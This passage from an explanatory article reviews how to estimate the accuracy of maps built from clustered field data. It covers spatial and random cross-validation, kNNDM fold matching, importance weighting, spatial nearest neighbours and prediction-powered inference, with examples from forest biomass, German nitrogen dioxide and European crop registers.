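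Wadoux and colleagues see no way to reconcile two aims of spatial cross-validation, which are to keep test points beyond the autocorrelation range and to avoid extrapolation. Moving the points further apart usually means more extrapolation. The result also depends on the mapmaker's choice of blocks or radius. They conclude that nobody should use the method to estimate map accuracy. They don't recommend random cross-validation for clustered data either, and would prefer a new random sample. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, several later mapping studies have nevertheless cited the paper to justify random cross-validation.

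### Where each argument holds

Part of the disagreement is over the word "independent". Roberts, Ploton and their colleagues use it to mean that the values at two places are uncorrelated. In sampling theory, two places are independent if choosing one doesn't affect the chance of choosing the other, which can be true even of places a metre apart. A random sample requires only this second kind of independence, so autocorrelation does not in itself invalidate a test. The Amazon simulation illustrates this by varying only the arrangement of the training cells, while the landscape, its autocorrelation and the type of model stayed the same. Random cross-validation went wrong only when the training cells were clustered.

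Copying the neighbours is not necessarily a fault in a map, either. Kriging does it on purpose, which is why it improved the peat depth scores in England. If every cell of a map had a training point 2 km away, a model that only copied could make a very good map. Real data are usually too clustered for that, so the practical warning still applies.

Wadoux and colleagues' simulation also has limits. It shows that a 350 km separation is far too long for 500 well-spread points, but a shorter one would have been less pessimistic. The map they used as the truth is one of the two carbon maps that Ploton and colleagues had criticised. Its makers derived it partly from satellite reflectance, and the 28 predictors included reflectance from the same type of sensor. The random forest was therefore probably relearning some of an earlier model's rules, which is easier than learning how real forests grow.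 This doesn't undermine the comparison of the tests, since the true error was known exactly. But in a real forest, errors may grow faster with distance from the training data, which would make random cross-validation of clustered data even more optimistic.

The most telling evidence on this point comes from *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include all four researchers from the Amazon study. The paper treated maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth and tried five arrangements of training points, 100 times each. One arrangement copied the layout of Ploton and colleagues' African plots, with its dense clusters and large gaps. For this layout, spatial cross-validation came closest to the true error, though it was still biased. So for the central African forest, the R²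 of 0.14 is probably nearer to the accuracy of the whole map than 0.53 is. However, Europe's landscapes are different, and nobody has checked this in Africa.

### Accuracy of a map and transfer of a model

Much of the dispute comes from asking two different questions. One is how accurate this particular map is on average across all its cells, many of which may lie close to training points. The other is whether the model has learned a relation between predictors and biomass that holds where there are no training points nearby.

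Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, make this distinction explicit. They extended the simulation by Roberts and colleagues, again with 100 artificial landscapes, and defined the true error as the error in the 99 landscapes that the model was not trained on. The true error averaged 0.715, while the average estimates were 0.440 from random cross-validation, 0.664 from block cross-validation and 0.743 from cross-validation with clusters. The best results came from test points that lay, on average, beyond the autocorrelation range. Even with the best settings, about 40% of the estimates fell outside the team's target range.

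Buffered leave-one-out did no better than random splitting in this simulation, with an average of 0.429. Roberts and colleagues had found it close to the truth. The difference may come from how the team combined the results. If they averaged the RMSE of each test set, a set with a single point would contribute its absolute error, and the average of absolute errors is never higher than the RMSE of the same errors.

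In these landscapes the models could train on every cell, so there was no unmeasured ground left to map. Transfer to another landscape was the only thing left to test. It is no surprise that spatial cross-validation did well here and badly in the Amazon, where the aim was to estimate the error of a map with training points all over it. The simulations agree once they are sorted by the error they were meant to estimate:

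| Simulation | Training data | Error to estimate | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney and colleagues | Every cell of one landscape | In 99 other landscapes | Far too optimistic | Closest, with suitable settings |
| Wadoux and colleagues | Spread over the map | Over the whole map | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic |
| Wadoux and colleagues | Clustered | Over the whole map | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
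| De Bruin and colleagues | Clustered, with large gaps | Over the whole map | Too optimistic | Closest, but biased |
| Linnenbrink and colleagues | In a separate region | In the region to be mapped | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

The last row comes from a rerun of the Amazon simulation with extra sampling designs, including one that made the model predict a region with no training points. Even spatial cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy in that design, because conditions in the new region were unlike any in the training data. The artificial landscapes are an easier test of transfer because the same rules generated all of them. Real regions can follow different rules, as the Douglas fir example suggests, so a good spatial cross-validation score is evidence of transfer only to places that resemble the held-back blocks.

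Roberts and colleagues had acknowledged much of this in 2017. They accepted that random cross-validation may give fair error estimates when a model only has to predict within the area it was trained on, and warned that spatial blocks can force a model to extrapolate during testing even when producing the finished map would not require it. Ploton and colleagues were less careful about this distinction. Their title refers to the performance of models, but they present their results as an explanation of why maps disagree.

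Wadoux and colleagues object that it is unclear what validating a model means, if not validating its map. This is a fair point, because a spatial cross-validation score has no definite meaning unless we know how far from the training data, and in what kind of place, the model has to work. But they go too far in suggesting that Ploton and colleagues did not examine how biomass relates to the predictors. That paper does so indirectly, by comparing its model with one based on coordinates alone.

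Which question matters depends on how the map will be used. A government that wants to know how much carbon its forests hold needs an accurate map, whether or not the model produced it by copying neighbouring measurements. A researcher who wants to know what controls nematode numbers needs the relation to be real. So does anyone tracking yearly forest loss by feeding new satellite images into an old model. If the model mainly uses the images to identify the location, it will keep predicting roughly the old biomass for a forest that has since become thinner.

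### What remains open for clustered data

The distinction does not give a mapmaker with clustered data a way to estimate the map's accuracy. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) frame the problem in a way that covers both camps. They treat each test point as a prediction task, such as predicting the value in a wet lowland cell 5 km from the nearest measurement. Cross-validation gives the average error over the test tasks, while map accuracy is the average error over the tasks in the map. The estimate is biased when the two mixtures of tasks differ in ways that affect the error.

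The central African figures can illustrate this. Suppose the RMSE is 56.5 tonnes per hectare in forest close to the inventory plots and 77.5 in forest further away. If 80% of the forest is close, the RMSE of the whole map is

√(0.8 × 56.5² + 0.2 × 77.5²) ≈ 61

If only 30% is close, it is about 72. In both cases, random cross-validation would give 56.5 and spatial cross-validation 77.5, because neither accounts for where the rest of the forest is.

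The true value may not lie between the two scores. It did for the clustered cells in the Amazon, but in the separate region that Linnenbrink and colleagues tested, both scores were too optimistic. Meyer and Pebesma argue that the test tasks have to resemble those in the map, which usually means controlling the distances between test and training points. They add that this is possible only if the reference data contain such distances. If all the points come from one cluster, no split can show how the model performs 500 km away. With a handful of clusters, a mapmaker can hold back one at a time, but this gives only a handful of independent cases for judging the error at long distances, even if the clusters contain thousands of points.

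## Matching and reweighting test points: simulations and proofs

Most real datasets fall between a single cluster and an even spread over the map. For these, random splitting tends to make the test too easy, and large blocks or buffers often make it too hard. Researchers have proposed two solutions. One arranges the folds (the groups that take turns as test data) so that test points lie about as far from training points as the map's cells do. The other keeps the folds as they are and changes how much each test error counts. Both use the locations of the map's cells or the conditions there, which ordinary cross-validation ignores.

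### Between interpolation and extrapolation

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues described a very common case in which the training points lie in a few dense patches with large gaps between them. A cell in the middle of a gap is inside the area that the points span, but predicting its value can be as hard as predicting one in a new region. They argued that textbooks often overlook this case by dividing predictions into interpolation, inside that area, and extrapolation, outside it.

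They therefore describe a continuum from interpolation to extrapolation. To place a dataset on it, they compare the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point with the distance from each map cell to its nearest training point. For a random sample, the two sets of distances are similar. Clustering shortens the distances between training points and lengthens the distances from map cells to training points. The difference is largest when all the training points lie outside the mapped region.

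Geographic distance is only a proxy for what makes a prediction hard. It works because distant places usually have different climates and soils, and so different predictor values. Distance can be informative even where the predictor values resemble those in the training data, because the model may lack an important predictor, or the mapped quantity may respond differently to rainfall there.

### How kNNDM chooses the folds

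Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, turned this comparison of distances into a test. They adapted buffered leave-one-out cross-validation so that the distances in the test matched those in the map. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, this took 4.8 days. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, cut this to 1.2 minutes by holding out whole folds. Their method, k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM), works as follows:

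1. Measure the distance from each map cell to its nearest training point.
2. Measure the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point. If a statistical test finds no sign that these distances are shorter than the first set, the data are not clustered, and ordinary random folds will do.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by their coordinates. Try up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from k (the number of folds wanted) up to one cluster per point.
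4. For each of these groupings, combine the clusters into k folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds.
5. For each resulting set of folds, measure how far each test point is from the nearest training point outside its own fold. Keep the set whose distances best match those from step 1.

A few clusters produce folds that are large blocks with long test distances, while many clusters produce folds almost as mixed as random ones. The method therefore moves between spatial and random cross-validation as the map requires.

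To measure the mismatch, Linnenbrink and colleagues use the Wasserstein statistic:

W = ∫ | G_test(r) − G_map(r) | dr

Here G_map(r) is the share of map cells with a training point within distance r, and G_test(r) is the same share for the test points. For two lists of equal length, W is the average gap between them after sorting each from shortest to longest. Suppose four map cells lie 2, 10, 30 and 60 km from their nearest training points, and a mapmaker compares three ways of making the folds:

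| Folds | Distances of four test points (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23 |
| Large blocks | 40, 50, 60, 80 | 32 |
| Small clusters | 3, 8, 25, 50 | 4.5 |

kNNDM would choose the small clusters. The mapmaker would then run the cross-validation and calculate one RMSE from all the test errors together, because the folds can differ in size and the distances match only when they are combined.

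The number of folds also matters. For strongly clustered points, two folds can give the best match, but each model then trains on only about half the data and does worse than the final model. In the 2024 simulations, two folds gave estimates that were too pessimistic, while four or six did better. For well-spread points, the team recommends at least ten folds.

### How well distance matching works

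The 2024 paper tested the method on an artificial landscape made from climate data for Spain and Portugal. The team placed 100 training points in five layouts, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each layout 100 times. kNNDM gave reliable estimates in all five. Random cross-validation failed for the clustered layouts, and spatial cross-validation mostly overestimated the error.

They also tested whether a better match of distances gives a better estimate, by keeping the poorly matching folds and comparing W with the size of the error in the estimated RMSE. W accounted for 66% of the variation in these errors. In a second simulation, with 5,000 training points on a biomass map of Europe, it accounted for only 28%, and kNNDM underestimated the RMSE for the most strongly clustered layout. The team suspects that differences in predictor space matter more at continental scale.

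Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation by Wadoux and colleagues 100 times for each of four layouts of training points: random, with some areas left empty, clustered, and entirely outside the region to be mapped. kNNDM estimated the map's RMSE reliably for the first three layouts. Random cross-validation did so only for the random layout, and cross-validation with spatial blocks generally overestimated the RMSE except when the model had to predict a new region.

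In that last case, kNNDM was too optimistic, as were spatial blocks, because testing far from the training points does not reproduce unfamiliar conditions. The estimate was more accurate when the team left out cells with conditions unlike those in the training data.

A mapmaker can detect this problem in advance with adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell the sampled places from the places to be mapped. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the sample resembles the places to be mapped. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) reports that once this dissimilarity reached 90%, none of the cross-validation methods tested was accurate.

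Even where the distances match well, kNNDM ignores other differences between places. A test point 5 km from its neighbour on a plain can stand in for a map cell 5 km from its neighbour in the mountains, where the error may be much larger. The folds also suit only one area, so anyone who extends the map has to choose them again. If mapmakers use the same folds to select predictors and to report the final score, the score may overstate the map's accuracy, because they have picked the model that happened to do best on those points. Linnenbrink and colleagues prefer a separate test set, split off by the same rule, when there are enough data.

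### Reweighting the errors

A polling firm that has interviewed too many pensioners can keep every interview and give each pensioner's answer less weight. Mapmakers can weight test errors the same way. The method comes from research on *covariate shift*, in which the mix of conditions where a model is used differs from the mix in its data.

Let t stand for a set of conditions, such as high rainfall on a steep slope. Let q(t) be the share of test points with those conditions, p(t) the share of map cells with them, and e(t) the model's average squared error there. Ordinary cross-validation estimates Σ q(t) e(t), but the mean squared error of the map is Σ p(t) e(t). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(t) gives

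Σ p(t) e(t) = Σ q(t) × [p(t) / q(t)] × e(t)

The right-hand side is an average over the test points, with each error multiplied by the weight p(t)/q(t), a method called importance weighting. So the errors at the test points are enough to estimate the error of the map if the weights are right. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that with leave-one-out cross-validation the weighted average equals, on average, the true error of a model trained on one point fewer. Their proof holds for any type of model and any measure of error.

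The derivation depends on two assumptions. First, e(t) is the same function on both sides, meaning that errors depend on the measured conditions in the same way everywhere. If the labelled bogs are mostly restoration sites, and the model does worse on untouched bogs with the same rainfall and slope, weighting by rainfall and slope will not correct the estimate. Nobody can detect this from the labelled data alone, because the errors are unknown where there are no labels.

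Second, every condition on the map has to occur among the test points. Where q(t) is zero, the weight divides by zero and there is no error to multiply. Problems begin well before q(t) reaches zero. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) cites research showing that the performance of weighted methods depends on how much the two sets of conditions overlap and how extreme the ratios become.

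The central African forest can illustrate both the correction and its cost. Suppose again that the RMSE is 56.5 tonnes per hectare close to the inventory plots and 77.5 further away, and that 30% of the forest is close. If 95% of the test points are close, the unweighted RMSE is about 58. The weights are 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.32 for close points and 0.70/0.05 = 14 for distant ones, and the weighted RMSE is the correct 72. But 5% of the points now carry 70% of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give about the same precision:

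n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 1,000 test points, it is only about 100 here.

Sugiyama and colleagues also showed how much weighting can matter when choosing a model. In a simple artificial problem, they trained a linear model on 150 points centred on one part of a curve and used it to predict values further along. They had to choose a setting that controls how the model treats its training points, and they repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The average test error was 0.356 when they chose the setting by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they used the weighted version, close to the 0.069 they could have achieved by looking at the test data. They knew the exact weights, but estimating them from data made little difference in this problem. They call the problem "weak" extrapolation because a few training points lay in the part of the curve where the model had to predict.

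### Weights from the density of the points

The simplest weights for a map depend only on the locations of the points. De Bruin and colleagues estimated the density of reference points around each place, then weighted each squared error from random cross-validation by one divided by that density. This resembles weighting a random sample by inclusion probabilities, except that the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from the pattern of points because nobody had set them in advance.

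They tried this on their maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 points in each layout:

| Layout | Result of weighting by density |
|---|---|
| Simple random | Close to the true error, as was random cross-validation |
| Even grid with small random shifts | Close to the true error, as was random cross-validation |
| Half the points in 20 of 100 zones | Less biased than random or spatial cross-validation |
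| 90% of the points in 10 of 100 zones | Less biased than both, but still much too optimistic, especially for soil carbon |
| Copy of the African plots, with large gaps | Strongly optimistic, while spatial cross-validation came closest |

In the fourth layout, if the zones are equal in size, points are 81 times as dense in the crowded zones as elsewhere. Exact weights would reduce the effective sample size from 5,000 to about 620. The estimated weights also left considerable bias, which the team thinks better density estimates might reduce. In the fifth layout, better estimates would not help much, because the gaps contain no points to weight.

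The team also tried a more elaborate method that uses the errors at the test points to simulate the map's errors everywhere. When they let the size of the errors vary with the density of the points, this method did about as well as weighting wherever the data had no large gaps. They recommend weighting for moderately clustered data because it is simpler. None of these methods gives a reliable margin of error, and the team describes estimating one as an unsolved problem for cross-validation in general.

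### Weights from conditions and distance

Density weights treat a sparsely sampled mountain and a sparsely sampled plain the same. Brenning and Suesse want the weights to reflect the conditions of each prediction task, such as climate, as well as its distance from the nearest training point. Matching climate alone would leave the score too optimistic, because a held-out point in a dense cluster is easy to predict even if its climate is rare.

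Their method, target-weighted cross-validation, first creates a wide range of tasks by using buffered leave-one-out cross-validation with a radius that varies from task to task. The same point can then serve as an easy task with a small radius and a hard one with a large radius. They suggest keeping at least 80% of the training data each time, so that the models being tested are not much worse than the final one.

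The method then weights the tasks by *raking*, a technique from opinion polling. A pollster may know how many voters are over 65 and how many live in the north, but not how many northerners are over 65. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches each known total. Brenning and Suesse use it to match the share of tasks in each distance class and in each class of each predictor. This is more stable than estimating p(t)/q(t) for every combination of conditions, but the weighted tasks may have the right share of high places and of remote places and still have the wrong share of places that are both. This matters if errors are large only in those places.

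Brenning and Suesse compared the methods on an artificial square landscape in which the random part of the mapped quantity became more variable from west to east. In each of 100 repetitions per scenario, they drew 200 points either at random, in ten clusters, or mostly from one end of this gradient. They tested a random forest and a kriging model. Only two methods were nearly unbiased for all three layouts and both models: target-weighted cross-validation, and a method that used the same range of tasks but estimated the ratio p(t)/q(t) directly.

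kNNDM removed the bias for the clustered points but not for those concentrated at one end. Matching distances does not correct the mix of conditions, and in that layout the mix was the main problem. An experimental version that matches distances in predictor space was biased for both non-random layouts. A second simulation, with an imaginary species and 18 environmental predictors, gave similar results.

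In the first simulation, the researchers knew that errors grew along the west–east gradient and included it in the weights. A real mapmaker has to guess which conditions affect the errors. Each added condition makes the weights more unequal, which is a reason not to include every candidate. With distance and one predictor, the effective sample size was 58% of the actual number of tasks for clustered points and 40% for points concentrated at one end. With four predictors in finer classes, it fell to 13% and 19%, respectively. The average bias still stayed small, but a mapmaker has only one dataset, and the estimate from it would have more random error.

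### Nitrogen dioxide in Germany

Clustered data can make a map look less accurate than it is. Brenning and Suesse also mapped average nitrogen dioxide levels in Germany in 2018, using 503 monitoring stations. Half the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where traffic makes pollution vary more from street to street. Most of the map is countryside, where levels are easier to predict.

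The weighted methods gave an RMSE typically 15 to 35% lower than the others, and a rough calculation shows this is plausible. In the paper's exploratory analysis, the error variance was about three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones. The densest 2% of the country contains half the stations. If the error variance there is 3 and elsewhere is 1, the mean squared error averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 over the stations but 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04 over the country. The map's RMSE over the country is then about 28% lower than its RMSE at the stations.

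Nobody knows the true error in this case, so the study does not prove that the weighted figure is right. The figure also rests on an effective sample size of only 63. Weighting by those two density classes alone would have left about 260, so most of the loss comes from also matching the other predictors and the distances. Even if the errors follow a normal distribution, 63 independent measurements determine an RMSE only to within about 17%.

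The lower figure is an estimate of the error for the average square kilometre of Germany, which is mostly farmland and forest. For a health study, the error where people live would matter more, and the unweighted score may be a better guide to it. Researchers could instead weight the tasks by population, which would give the urban stations most of the weight.

### When more data do not help

Simulations show how a method performed in a few landscapes. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (Burt, Shen and Broderick, 2024) proposes a more general check. At a minimum, a method's estimated error should approach the true error as validation points become dense enough for every place to have one arbitrarily close by. The paper proves that two common methods can fail this requirement. It assumes that the model is fixed in advance and trained without the validation data.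 The places of interest are also fixed, and may be all the cells of a map or just a few cities.

The first method is the plain holdout average, which counts every validation error equally. Suppose places lie along a line from 0 to 1, the true value at each place equals its position, and a model always predicts 0. The only place of interest is position 1, where the model's error is 1. Validation points arrive one by one. Prime-numbered points (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and so on) land at random along the line, and the rest land at 0, where the model is right.

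There are infinitely many primes, so the points eventually fill the line as densely as we like. But primes become rarer, and only about 8% of the first million numbers are prime. With a million validation points, the average error is about 0.04, and it approaches 0 as the number of points grows, while the true error stays at 1. The holdout estimate is biased because it averages over the places that happen to have data, and adding points does not remove the bias if they keep landing in the wrong place. A pollution network that keeps adding most of its stations in cities has a milder form of the same problem.

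One remedy is to estimate the error at each place of interest from the nearest validation point alone. This works in the example above because the nearest point gets ever closer to position 1, but it fails when measurements are noisy. Suppose a land cover map has a 30% chance of being wrong at a certain place. The nearest validation point is either right or wrong, so the estimated error rate is either 0 or 100%, however close that point is. The estimate is about right on average, but its variance is high, so any single estimate can be far off. Most of this noise averages out over a map with thousands of cells, provided the cells have many different nearest points, but it does not average out over a handful of cities.

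### Choosing the number of neighbours

One compromise is to average the errors at the k nearest validation points. A larger k reduces the noise but brings in points from further away, where the error may be different. Burt and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing k based only on the total number of validation points works in every case, so the choice has to depend on where the points are. The noise remains if k stays small. If k keeps growing as points are added, then in some layouts points build up so slowly around the place of interest that the k nearest always include distant ones.

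Their theorem shows how. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the estimated and the true error is at most

L × ρₖ + Δ × √[½ ln(2/δ)] × √(Σ wᵢ²)

The first term bounds the bias. L is the most that the model's average error can change per unit of distance, and ρₖ is the largest distance from any place of interest to its k-th nearest validation point. The second term bounds the noise. Δ is the largest possible error, and wᵢ is the weight that validation point i receives in the final average. Since the weights add to 1, √(Σ wᵢ²) is 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. A point that is the nearest neighbour of half the map would make this term large.

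The method, *spatial nearest neighbours*, calculates this limit for k = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses the k that gives the smallest limit. Burt and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true error as the validation points fill the area.

A calculation for a single place shows roughly how much data the guarantee requires. Suppose each prediction is either right (0) or wrong (1), the error rate changes by at most one percentage point per kilometre, and we want 95% confidence. With evenly spread validation points, one per 100 km², the best choice is k = 32, and the limit on the mistake in the estimated error rate is about 0.56, which is too large to be useful. With one point per square kilometre, the best choice is k = 256, and the limit falls to about 0.18. The limit covers the worst case, so the actual mistake is usually much smaller.

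The researchers therefore also compared the three methods in experiments. In one, they trained a model on 40,000 sales of flats in England and Wales outside London, then used each method to estimate the model's error when predicting prices in London. Most of the validation sales were also outside London, so the holdout average substantially underestimated the error. Both neighbour methods did well. For wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the holdout estimate was badly biased and the single nearest neighbour estimate was too noisy; only spatial nearest neighbours came close to the true error. In a partly simulated test of temperatures in five large US cities, the holdout did slightly better than spatial nearest neighbours.

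The choice of method can also change which model looks best. With the real temperatures for the five cities, where the true error is unknown, the holdout gave average errors of 0.83 °C for one model and 0.90 °C for another. Spatial nearest neighbours also gave the first model a lower error, 0.53 °C against 0.61 °C. But the single nearest neighbour gave the second model the lower error, 0.44 °C against 0.61 °C.

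### What the smoothness assumption demands

The theorem assumes that the model's average error differs between any two places by no more than L times the distance between them. This assumption is reasonable for air temperature over flat country, but many maps have sharp edges. A cropland map may be nearly always right in the middle of a field and wrong half the time at its boundary, 20 metres away. L would then have to be at least 25 per kilometre. To keep the bias term below 0.1, the k nearest validation points would all have to lie within 4 metres of each place of interest.

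Researchers seldom know the value of L in practice, so Burt and colleagues suggest setting it to 1 when choosing k. The estimate still approaches the true error as the data become dense. With a limited number of points, however, the choice of k depends on whether distances are in metres or kilometres, and the calculated limit is no longer guaranteed. The theorem also assumes that the random errors at different validation points are independent. If surveyors used the same faulty probe at all the sites around a bog, averaging more of those sites would not remove the probe's error.

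Burt and colleagues state that their requirement does not cover predictions far from any data. The bias term in their formula can become too large to be useful there. For example, if a patch of forest lies 300 km from the nearest inventory plot, and the error rate can change by one percentage point per kilometre, the bias term alone is at least 3, although an error rate can never exceed 1.

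## Tests on complete crop registers: correcting for unrepresentative field labels

Farmers in the European Union who claim subsidies declare every year which crop they grow on each parcel of land. In some regions, researchers can look up the crop on every declared parcel. They can imitate a sparse field survey by hiding most of these records, then check whether the remaining ones give a crop map the right score. The simulations by Wadoux, De Bruin and their colleagues had to treat an existing map as the truth. Farmers' declarations are closer to the truth, although some are wrong.

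Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) ran this test in five regions of France, Germany and Slovenia for *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, which Microsoft published in November. They wanted to know how much collecting field labels where it is convenient distorts a crop map's score, and whether a method called prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct the distortion.

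### How field teams choose their fields

Crop labels are cheapest to collect close to a road. For IITA's *Ghana Crop type labels 2024*, a team drove through northern Ghana with a camera on the car roof and identified the crops from the images. Other teams work in a few chosen districts. In 2025, the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, surveyed four pilot districts in Rwanda, all known as "food basket" areas. *Missing(ness) in action* (Carletto, Kilic and colleagues, 2013) describes household surveys in which interviewers measure only the plots within a set radius of the farmer's home. In such surveys, as many as a third of the plots commonly go unmeasured.

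It is not obvious how much harm this does. Waldner, Bellemans and colleagues (2019), in *Roadside collection of training data for cropland mapping is viable*, used reference maps of four study sites to compare random sampling with sampling along roads. The roadside samples were less representative of the land, but the maps trained on them were only about 2% less accurate. Sampling along transects, a more restricted form of the roadside method, reduced accuracy by up to 15%. In every design, however, the non-crop points were chosen at random, because people can recognise such land in satellite images. A team that takes all its points from the road may do worse. The comparison also covers only the labels' effect on the map. If a team also tests the map with these labels, the accuracy score can be wrong too.

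### Six rules for picking convenient parcels

Zaytar and colleagues identified six such habits in survey guidelines and earlier studies, and turned each into a rule for drawing parcels. Under a rule, parcel x has the relative sampling weight

π(x) = 0.002 + 0.998 × f(x)

where f(x) lies between 0 and 1. For the road rule, f(x) = exp(−z/s), where z is the distance to the nearest road, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s sets how strongly the team prefers short distances. With s = 0.1, a parcel at z = 0.5 has less than a hundredth of the weight of a parcel beside the road. The constant 0.002 gives even the least convenient parcel a small chance.

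In each run, the team drew 5,000 parcels at random to represent the region and another 1,000 under one of the rules. They hid the labels of the 5,000 and trained an XGBoost model on the 1,000 to tell the region's main crop from all other crops. The main crop was silage maize in Osnabrück, Germany, and vines in the other four regions. The model's predictors were AlphaEarth embeddings, which summarise satellite data for each place in 64 numbers. The team estimated macro-F1 by random cross-validation on the 1,000 parcels and calculated the true value from the hidden labels of the 5,000.

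The gap between the two scores, averaged over 16 runs, depended on both the rule and the region:

| Parcels the rule favours | Average gap in macro-F1 across the five regions | Region with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −0.008 to +0.009 | – |
| Near a road | −0.020 to +0.007 | – |
| Near a settlement | −0.009 to +0.012 | – |
| On low ground | +0.008 to +0.115 | Vaucluse |
| On gentle slopes | +0.022 to +0.112 | Goriška |
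| In one pilot area | +0.011 to +0.171 | Vaucluse |
| Large | +0.031 to +0.198 | Goriška |

A skewed sample inflates the score only if the model does worse on the parcels the team skips. In these regions, fields near a road were apparently about as easy to classify as the rest, so the road rule did little harm. Small parcels were harder, presumably because a larger share of their satellite pixels also contain neighbouring land. Neglecting them raised the score by almost 0.20 in Goriška, Slovenia. No rule had much effect in Osnabrück.

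The gaps are towards the upper end of what these rules produce, because the team chose regions where it expected large gaps and, for each rule, kept whichever of the six strengths it tried gave the largest average gap. But it applied the rules one at a time, while a real field team may avoid steep, small and remote parcels all at once.

### How PPI works

PPI estimates a quantity from a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases, then corrects the result with the errors seen on a few labelled ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it under that name. For an average, the formula is

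estimate = (1/M) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the M unlabelled cases and the second over the n labelled ones. X is the features of a case, f(X) is the prediction and Y is the truth.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 5,000 parcels as vineyards. Surveyors then visit 100 random parcels, 32 of which the model had marked. They find vines on 25 of those 32 and on one other parcel, for a total of 26. The model overcounted by 6 parcels in 100, so the PPI estimate subtracts 6 percentage points from 30%, giving 24%.

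The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s²/n + v/M)

where s² is the variance of the errors Y − f(X) and v is the variance of the predictions. The second term is tiny because M is large. The margin in the example is 5.6 percentage points, against 8.6 for the 100 visits without the model. To do as well without the model, the surveyors would have to visit about 240 parcels.

A poor model does not bias the estimate, but its large errors on the labelled cases widen the interval. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that PPI reduces the number of labels needed by a share roughly equal to the model's R².

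Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PPI on 1,596 parcels of land in the Amazon with reliable records of deforestation. When they treated a satellite model's predictions as the truth, they got a narrow confidence interval that did not contain the real rate of forest loss. To show that any forest had been lost, they needed 35 labels without the predictions and 21 with PPI. Survey statisticians had long used PPI's formula for an average, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, and to models of any kind.

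Basic PPI requires the labelled cases to be a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones, so roadside labels would only correct for the errors a model makes by the roadside. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts PPI to surveys that sample some cases more heavily than others, by weighting each labelled case by one divided by its inclusion probability. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) develops versions for measuring a classifier's performance when labelled and unlabelled cases have a different mix of features. Inclusion probabilities are known for a planned survey, but the mapmaker has to estimate them for a roadside campaign.

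### Getting the weights from a classifier

Zaytar and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second XGBoost model to tell the labelled parcels from the unlabelled ones, much as in adversarial validation. If this model gives a labelled parcel the probability r of belonging to the labelled group, the parcel's weight is

w = (1 − r) / r

Suppose large valley parcels make up 500 of the 5,000 unlabelled parcels and 400 of the 1,000 labelled ones. Each then has an r of 400/900 and a weight of 1.25. Small hillside parcels also make up 500 of the unlabelled parcels, but only 2 of the labelled ones, so each has an r of 2/502 and a weight of 250. Both types have a total weight of 500, as they should, because they are equally common in the region.

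These weights estimate the ratio used in importance weighting, up to a constant factor. They can remove the bias only if labelled and unlabelled parcels with the same features have the same error rate.

Macro-F1 is not a simple average over parcels, so the team corrects its ingredients. These are each class's shares of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), from which F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The corrected value of each share is

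(1/M) Σ g(Xⱼ) + Σ wᵢ [h(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) − g(Xᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

Here h is, for example, 1 if the parcel is a true positive and 0 if it is not, and g is the crop model's estimate of h. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that a parcel is a vineyard, g is 0.8 for true positives and 0.2 for false positives. If the label is wheat, the errors are −0.8 for true positives and +0.8 for false positives, and the parcel's weight determines how much they change the result.

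The team tests each model only on labels it wasn't trained on, using the cross-fitting approach from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). The score applies to the five cross-validation models, each trained on 80% of the labels. A final model trained on all the labels would usually score slightly higher.

### How well the correction worked

In one run in Vaucluse, in southern France, the rule drew labels mostly from low ground, where the model made fewer errors. The true macro-F1 was 0.769. Random cross-validation gave 0.903, block cross-validation with 5 km blocks gave 0.887, and PPI gave 0.775.

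Most runs gave worse results. For the full comparison, the team simulated 32 new surveys for each rule in each region, 960 in all. The table shows the average error on each region's worst rule. In Vaucluse and Bouches-du-Rhône, that rule favoured a pilot area, and in the other three regions it favoured large parcels. A positive number means the method overstated macro-F1.

| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Bouches-du-Rhône | Hérault | Osnabrück |
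|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | +0.170 | +0.192 | +0.111 | +0.119 | +0.026 |
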